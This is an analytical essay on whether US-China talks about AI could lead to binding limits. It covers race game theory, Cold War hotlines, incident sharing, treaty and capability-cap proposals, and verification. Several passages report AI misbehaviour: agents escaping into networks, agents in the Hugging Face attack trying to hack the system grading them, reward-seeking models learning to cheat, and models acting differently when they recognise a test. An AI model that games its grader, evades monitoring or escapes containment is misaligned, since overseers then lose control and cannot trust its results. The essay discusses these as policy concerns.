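People who think AI is the second game expect the winner to gain a large and lasting advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that, around the time campaigners called for a ban, the chief executive of China's Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

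*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind this view imply the first game. If superintelligence could defeat any army, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. A rival that saw it coming might attack the data centres before the work was finished. Even success would give the few people in charge of the system enormous power over their own country. A government that understood this would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only because it expected others to.

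The printed payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap* doesn't match this argument. Read in the usual order, the table makes holding back a country's best choice whatever its rival does, so trust wouldn't matter. Swapping the two numbers in each outcome where only one country holds back turns the game into a trust dilemma, in which a country should hold back if its rival is more than 11% likely to do so. In my first game, the threshold is 67%, so people who agree that AI is a trust dilemma can still differ on how much trust is required.

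Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build one. If talks convinced it that the second probability was only 5%, it would hold back.

Roussel and colleagues compare a full pause with a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their model, both countries race if they think the harm from losing control would be small compared with the gains from winning, and both pause if they think it would be large. In between, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the country behind races to overtake it. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level.

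The paper concedes that the conditions for a pause currently look limited, but argues that people increasingly see AI as dangerous. Much of its evidence comes from open letters and American polls, which are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese views have changed. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to four participants cited in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). By May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment argued that concern about extreme risks was no longer one-sided. It noted that Shanghai AI Lab had run its own tests for such risks, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic had described the results as similar to his company's.

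A country that is behind may be harder to persuade than one that is ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove players toward unsafe choices in a repeated game. In each round, the unsafe choice earns more points whatever the other player does. Over the whole game, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both therefore do better by always choosing safety if the risk of disaster is above about 13%.

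Probably no single game describes competition in AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. This distinction seems sensible, because a developer has a reason to seal its test environment properly even if its rivals don't: doing so protects the developer itself. Giving up a chance at military dominance is a much larger sacrifice, and friendly conversation is unlikely to be enough to bring it about.

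### The hotline

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the September 2026 incident channel to a nuclear hotline in its headline. The original Cold War hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) retells the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin's story that his embassy gave its telegrams to a messenger and prayed he wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way.

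That December the United States proposed a direct link for emergencies. It saw no need to list every possible use of the link in advance, according to the official history reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). When the two governments signed the agreement on June 20, 1963, Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step" and hoped broader measures would follow.

During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the Moscow-Washington hotline to prevent the Soviet Union from misunderstanding American fleet movements, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) found that Moscow used it much more broadly than the 1963 agreement had intended. The agreement's loose terms probably helped, because leaders could decide for themselves what counted as an emergency. An AI incident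 channel needs clearer terms because it relies on reports from companies.

It is hard to prove that the hotline prevented a war. Ruhl notes that most crisis messages are secret and that nobody can rerun history without the link. The hotline clearly didn't end the arms race, as the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew about tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s. It helped with misunderstandings, which neither side wanted, but didn't change the reasons for building weapons.

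### Incidents at sea

American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other in the 1960s. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on May 25, 1972, during President Nixon's Moscow summit with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

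Under the agreement, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchange information about incidents through the naval attachés posted to each other's capitals, and meet every year to review the agreement. The Federation of American Scientists says a 1973 protocol banned simulated attacks on non-military ships.

Serious incidents became much rarer but did not disappear. Bogart, in *Incidents at Sea*, reports that Winkler's history lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues in a Wilson Center essay that each government wanted to reduce incidents in the way that best suited its own strategy, and that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension.

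Zhang's argument is a good reason not to expect too much, but fewer collisions were still worth having. The agreement probably lasted because it required little of either navy. Neither had to give up a ship, and neither wanted a navigational mistake to start a war. The yearly meetings also let officers discuss what had gone wrong without waiting for a crisis.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose something similar for AI, based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement that the United States and China signed in 1998. Officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for warnings, and review incidents. Godek and Elmgren think such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both sides see some benefit.

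### When China doesn't answer

China and the United States already have several emergency hotlines. They agreed on one between their presidents in 1998, one between their defence ministries in 2008, and one for cybercrime in 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes how China has responded to American calls in a crisis.

| Year | Crisis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
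| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley uses the defence line to reassure his counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, can't reach their counterparts |
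| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Defence minister Wei Fenghe refuses Austin's call |

After the balloon incident, China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Americans had thought the defence line existed for this kind of event.

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the pattern. Chinese leaders believe such lines make the United States more willing to take risks near China. Some Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain an advantage. And officials below the top leadership can't safely talk to a foreign government until their superiors have agreed on a response, which may take days.

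The 2020 call worked because China feared an attack and wanted to know American intentions. This suggests that Beijing would be fairly willing to take a call about an American AI agent loose in a Chinese network. It might be much less willing if a Chinese agent had broken into an American network and Washington was calling to complain.

Some of these problems have practical remedies. Freeman and McFarland support Ruhl's proposal for a text-based line that would let a junior official confirm receiving a message without having to reply. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, logogram recommends a dedicated AI line because the existing ones are too slow and lack adequate expertise, procedures and resilience. Better equipment won't help if Chinese leaders have decided not to talk, but a dedicated line might keep discussion of an AI accident separate from disputes over Taiwan.

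### The Pugwash scientists

Scientists can sometimes correct beliefs that diplomats can't. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The meetings continued throughout the Cold War, and the organisation behind them shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

The best-known influence of the Pugwash conferences concerned missile defence. At the 1964 conference in India, American scientists argued that such defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. The Soviet participants were unconvinced, and as late as 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told the Americans that defensive weapons were moral. In 1972, the two countries signed a treaty strictly limiting missile defences.

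The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between scientists helped change Soviet policy on missile defences. That is plausible, because Soviet scientists who attended such meetings also advised their government. But missile defences were expensive and didn't work well, and the Soviet Union had a strong interest in limiting the American system, so it might have changed its policy anyway.

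Even on the favourable reading, the argument took eight years to lead to a treaty. AI scientists have less time, but they can run a test and show their counterparts the result, whereas the Pugwash scientists had to argue about a nuclear war that nobody had seen.

### A promise about hacking

Public promises between the United States and China have a mixed record. In September 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets for its companies. The United States had been preparing sanctions, so China clearly risked them if it broke the promise.

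In 2016 the security company FireEye reported far fewer break-ins by groups based in China, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China was breaking it. The agreement may have reinforced a change that Xi wanted for other reasons, such as bringing China's hackers under tighter control. The case also shows that a promise loses force when the penalty for breaking it no longer deters. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less goodwill to lose.

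### What rivals can safely share

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic information about permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both sides gained from preventing an accidental detonation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons.

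AI safety research is hard to separate from the technology it makes safer. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train it to produce the kind that people rate highly. This makes models better behaved but also much more useful. Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation could advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology, or give a rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

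They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and shared protocols. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Cooperation on shared computing infrastructure and evaluations (tests of what models can do) is harder. The table applies their reasoning to three kinds of information.

| Information | Safer to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Ways to make results reliable, or to test the systems that monitor models | Techniques that draw out a model's strongest hacking or weapons abilities |
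| Incident data | What the agent did, how staff noticed, and which safeguard failed | Software flaws that nobody has fixed, or details of a victim's network |
| Model details | General standards for protecting a model's weights | The weights, the training methods, and the security measures a company actually uses |

Evaluation methods need the most care because a technique for measuring an ability can also improve it. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers then built the instruction into some products.

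Incident data is more promising. A description of how an agent escaped can help every developer prevent another escape without making agents much more intelligent. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition of an AI incident, then deciding who should receive which details. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly suggests that discussing incident reports and risk management may be safer than cooperating on technical matters.

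Later proposals are a little bolder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists some risk evaluations among the areas where rivals could cooperate, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because one country could use a safer AI system against another, which isn't a concern with safer airliners.

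At an October event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to build test environments that really contain a model, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Neither exchange would reveal how to get the best hacking performance from a model. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including those already public.

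A less obvious risk of sharing safety methods is that a developer going slowly because it can't control its models could then go faster. The United States would face a safer but stronger competitor. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the United States is more worried about a Chinese developer causing an accident or about China taking the lead in AI.

### The case against talking

Sceptics can point to a poor record. Dylan Welch, who supports building channels with China, admits in a German Marshall Fund article that recent engagement has produced little but frustration. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the October event that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage. The two countries see the risks differently, and negotiators lack the data they need. Lewis thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

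Some fear that China could use talks to gain time, for example by asking the United States to delay export controls while Chinese companies catch up. This would work only if the United States agreed to postpone something. It doesn't seem to have done so, since it tightened its chip rules in November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met. The objection would be much stronger against a deal that gave China chips in exchange for vague assurances about safety.

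Talks can also leak information, especially from the country that is ahead. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that when nuclear cooperation began, the United States led in every area and China was eager to learn. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Fear of leaks can therefore end cooperation even on subjects that are safe to discuss. Private experts have kept some of the cooperation going. In July 2026, the American nonprofit NTI held talks with Chinese organisations on nuclear security, although official engagement had lapsed (NTI, 2026).

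A third complaint is that talks make governments look responsible when they have changed nothing. Freeman and McFarland found that China often negotiates new crisis lines after a confrontation, then leaves them unused in the next one. A dialogue could also give politicians an excuse to put off laws at home. There is little sign of this so far, since Congress and California both moved towards stricter rules in the months after the AI dialogue was announced. Outsiders can reduce the risk by judging talks on what happens afterwards, such as whether anyone tests the incident channel, rather than on how often officials meet.

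Former officials reply that even unproductive talks are useful. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Biden, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that private meetings are valuable but can't replace contact between governments, "even if it is quite modest at first". Chan makes a similar point about China, where officials need approval from the top to engage seriously.

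Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, makes the more hard-headed argument that talks show Americans where China is going with AI and what its successes and failures are (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In her view, a country that stays away can no longer understand its rival's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

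The United States can learn from talks with China, too. Even questions can be revealing. A delegation that keeps asking how to contain an escaped agent, for example, is probably worried that its own agents could escape. But Chinese officials can learn just as much from American questions, and they can also read Chu's remarks. If they believe that Washington wants to talk in order to find weaknesses to exploit, they will send people who know little and will say very little.

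## Could dialogue lead to binding limits?

Talks can lead to binding limits if governments sign a treaty, if each passes a matching law at home, or if the UN Security Council imposes a duty on every member state. Nobody has yet used any of these routes to limit frontier AI. The main proposals differ over where to start and whether developers should slow down or stop.

### Starting with biological weapons

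Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries begin with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. According to Roytburg, governments would next build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* that Amodei saw the two main risks as misuse and models advancing beyond their developers' ability to control them.

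A ban on AI-made biological weapons is an easy start because no government admits to wanting such weapons. On its own it would add little, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from developing them by any method. It would be more useful if it obliged governments to make developers test whether their models can help people build these weapons, and block that help. The UN Security Council could impose that duty without a treaty. Its resolution 1540 has required every country since 2004 to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists.

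Verification would be much harder, and biological weapons are a discouraging place to begin. Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. In a UN speech in September 2025, Trump promised an "AI verification system" to help enforce the convention, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. Software might spot suspicious purchases or unusual research, but inspectors would still have to visit laboratories.

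Two days after Amodei spoke, the United States and China announced their incident channel, which is in effect a small version of his last step. Starting there makes some sense, because a warning is useful without any wider agreement, whereas a ban offers no reassurance unless compliance can be checked.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a broader plan, in which each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has promised to do this. Democratic countries and their companies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, they would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a lot from their failures. He did not think this was true in 2023,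 when campaigners first called for a pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable" and asks instead for laws that include a speed limit on AI building its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. He also wants the United States to keep its chip controls while it negotiates with China, which would do nothing to ease Chinese suspicions that the United States is trying to contain China.

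### A treaty to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, has drafted a treaty to halt the race to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models.

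The treaty's upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would have forbidden it.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But if training becomes three times as efficient every year, then after three years reaching the same capability would take 1/27 of the computation, and the same chips could do it in about ten weeks. In that case, a limit on computation alone would fail within a few years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research, mainly work on better algorithms for general AI, while still allowing specialised systems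 such as self-driving cars.

The halt might last for decades. Leaders could lift it once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI and there was strong protection against misuse.

Part of this design may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. They warned that once a model could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how developers trained them. A year later, Anthropic expected to soon meet its own threshold for research dramatically accelerated by AI. Under a treaty written now, governments would probably have to monitor ordinary use of the strongest models, which is far more intrusive than overseeing training alone.

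Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not want this treaty today. They propose a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, so its first steps would look much like Amodei's. The two sides disagree about where those steps should lead. Amodei wants to keep building at a slower pace, while MIRI thinks nobody should build superintelligence until researchers have solved problems that might take more than a few extra years.

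They also explain why a pause by only the United States and China would not be enough. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

### A limit on intelligence

OpenAI's leaders want companies to set limits themselves. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) describes a Berkeley conference in October 2026 where executives, officials and campaigners debated whether to cap how smart a model can be. The next month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

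Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could loosen a limit as safety methods improved or people became more capable, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before exceeding one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

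The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

If every word gets a probability of 1/4, perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. It is also 4 if half the words get 1/2 and the other half get 1/8. A model that was always certain and right would score 1, so lower is better.

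Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that loss on OpenAI's private code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time models began solving open mathematical problems. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1. Companies would have to measure perplexity very precisely, because small differences in it can accompany enormous differences in ability.

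Perplexity has an advantage as a basis for limits because a company can estimate it before an expensive training run. It falls fairly predictably as developers add computation, whereas scores on tests of hacking or biology are much harder to predict.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the chance to work on shared measures, but argued that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

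First, loss leaves out much of what makes models capable. It describes a model after pretraining, when the model has learned to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. The table gives some of Kaplan's figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
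|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four models but ranked third in capability. A limit set at a text-prediction loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

The second drawback is that companies could easily game the measure. oaoage explains that a developer can move the score by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' scores are falling but not the scores themselves.

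Finally, a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model rewarded for results can learn to cheat to get the reward. Amodei says that during the attack on Hugging Face, the agents tried to hack the system that was grading them.

These objections are convincing against limits based on perplexity alone. But Pachocki had suggested basing limits on loss "and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than they appear from the argument. Anthropic would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

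A better yardstick would not make the proposal binding. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They left it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI had also said in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should decide the bounds democratically, but admitted that it did not know how to arrange this.

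The companies might not be legally allowed to make the agreement. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. A limit is therefore most likely to become binding the way safety frameworks did in California, where companies made a promise first and legislators then wrote it into law. China would have to pass a matching law for the limit to apply to both countries.

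### How would anyone check?

The proposed verification methods are layered so that one can catch what another misses. The table draws mainly on a 2025 analysis by Scher and colleagues.

| Method | Feasible now? | What it could miss | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chips | Mostly, for new chips, because few factories make them; officials would have to track down older ones | Smuggled chips and false records | How much computing power a country has, and where |
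| Inspecting data centres | Yes, if governments let inspectors in | Secret sites, and activity between visits | Layout, security and customers |
| Checking what chips compute | Only partly, with inspectors on site; tamper-proof devices need more work | Banned training that looks like permitted use | Possibly a model's weights and training methods |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Small, loyal teams | Spies' sources, and researchers' names and secrets |

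Officials would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and surprise inspections. Asking owners to declare them would not be enough, because each government would suspect the other of hiding some.

Checking what chips compute is the weakest layer. Inspectors would first try to tell whether a chip was training a new model or running an old one. But during reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which can look a lot like serving customers. Reinforcement learning, which Kaplan fears companies would turn to, is therefore one of the harder training methods to detect.

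Researchers may be easier to monitor than algorithms. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview many of them. Inspectors could also require medium-sized training runs to use approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs would suggest that someone had done banned research.

Using several detection methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three methods each have a 50% chance of finding a secret project. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. But if all three rely on the same list of sites, and the project has a 30% chance of being missing from it, the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.875, or about 61%. Whistleblowers and spies are valuable partly because they can reveal projects that aren't on the list.

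Companies have begun to test a milder kind of verification domestically. Amodei says that Anthropic is working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord recommends similar steps to the rest of the industry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that these evaluators monitor how much of a company's AI research is automated, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A limit on the pace of AI development would require measurements like these, though outsiders would have to check how the company defined them.

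Even friendly inspection produces conflicts over secrets, as METR found when Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from its published assessment. Chinese inspectors in the United States would presumably see less than METR did, and American inspectors in China would have the same problem. The two governments could agree on inspectors who report only whether a site has kept the rules, but each would have to trust the inspectors' verdict without seeing the evidence.

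### Ozone and autonomous weapons

Of the encouraging precedents, the ozone agreements moved fastest from dialogue to binding limits. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed to binding cuts under the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

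Because of the convention, negotiators already had a forum and a process when the alarming evidence arrived from other sources. This is a good argument for holding talks before anyone is ready to accept limits.

Other conditions helped too. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, backed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and a fund set up in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the change. Cheating can also be detected by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

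Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, have gone much more slowly. They began in Geneva in 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed 11 nonbinding guiding principles. In 2023 they gave a group of experts until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a treaty. Even if the experts agree on those elements, governments would still have to negotiate any treaty. More than 12 years after the first meeting, no treaty specifically on these weapons is in force.

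Many countries want a treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among the three opposed. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement, and the countries that invest most in these weapons would lose the most from limits on them. Meanwhile, armies have used increasingly autonomous drones in Ukraine.

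Frontier AI resembles CFCs in one way that would make limits easier to agree on: a handful of companies build the models, and even fewer make the chips. In other respects it is closer to autonomous weapons. Governments expect military advantages from it, its makers have no substitute to sell, and air sampling can't detect a secret training run as it can CFC emissions. A ban on AI-made biological weapons would have better prospects than a cap on capability, because governments would give up much less.

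The decision rule also matters. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, a council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. They could make changes without waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree, but either could still block a change.

### Objections to binding limits

That council also gives other countries a reason to object. Two governments would decide who may train a large model, and countries that don't have one could not build their own. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Pakistan's foreign minister expressed similar fears at the Security Council. Monitoring chips and researchers could also help a government control its own citizens.

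Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is near and its builders can control it. Someone who doubts either point will see the new powers as the more immediate danger. Offering other countries a vote would answer part of the complaint.

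Another objection is that countries would cheat, even with inspections, if the gain outweighed the penalty. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the treaty. Destroying existing chips would slow cheating, because a country might then need ten years or more to rebuild. But it would also take away useful AI services, so the draft treaty leaves the chips in place and relies on monitoring.

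Enforcement is also a weakness of the treaty. It starts with diplomacy and sanctions, but the treaty lets countries go further to disrupt a dangerous project. Governments have sabotaged or bombed nuclear facilities in countries that had no nuclear weapons. Doing the same to a data centre in the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons, could start the kind of war the treaty was meant to prevent.

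Amodei objects to a halt mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits. He also thinks careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts this and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, though he agrees with Amodei that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree largely about whether companies can reduce the chance of extinction while continuing to build AI, and governments have no agreed way to measure that chance.

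Altman and Brockman propose a limit that officials can loosen. This would do less harm than a fixed limit if the danger turned out to be small. But the companies would have a strong reason to argue for loosening it early, and they would supply most of the evidence that their safeguards worked.
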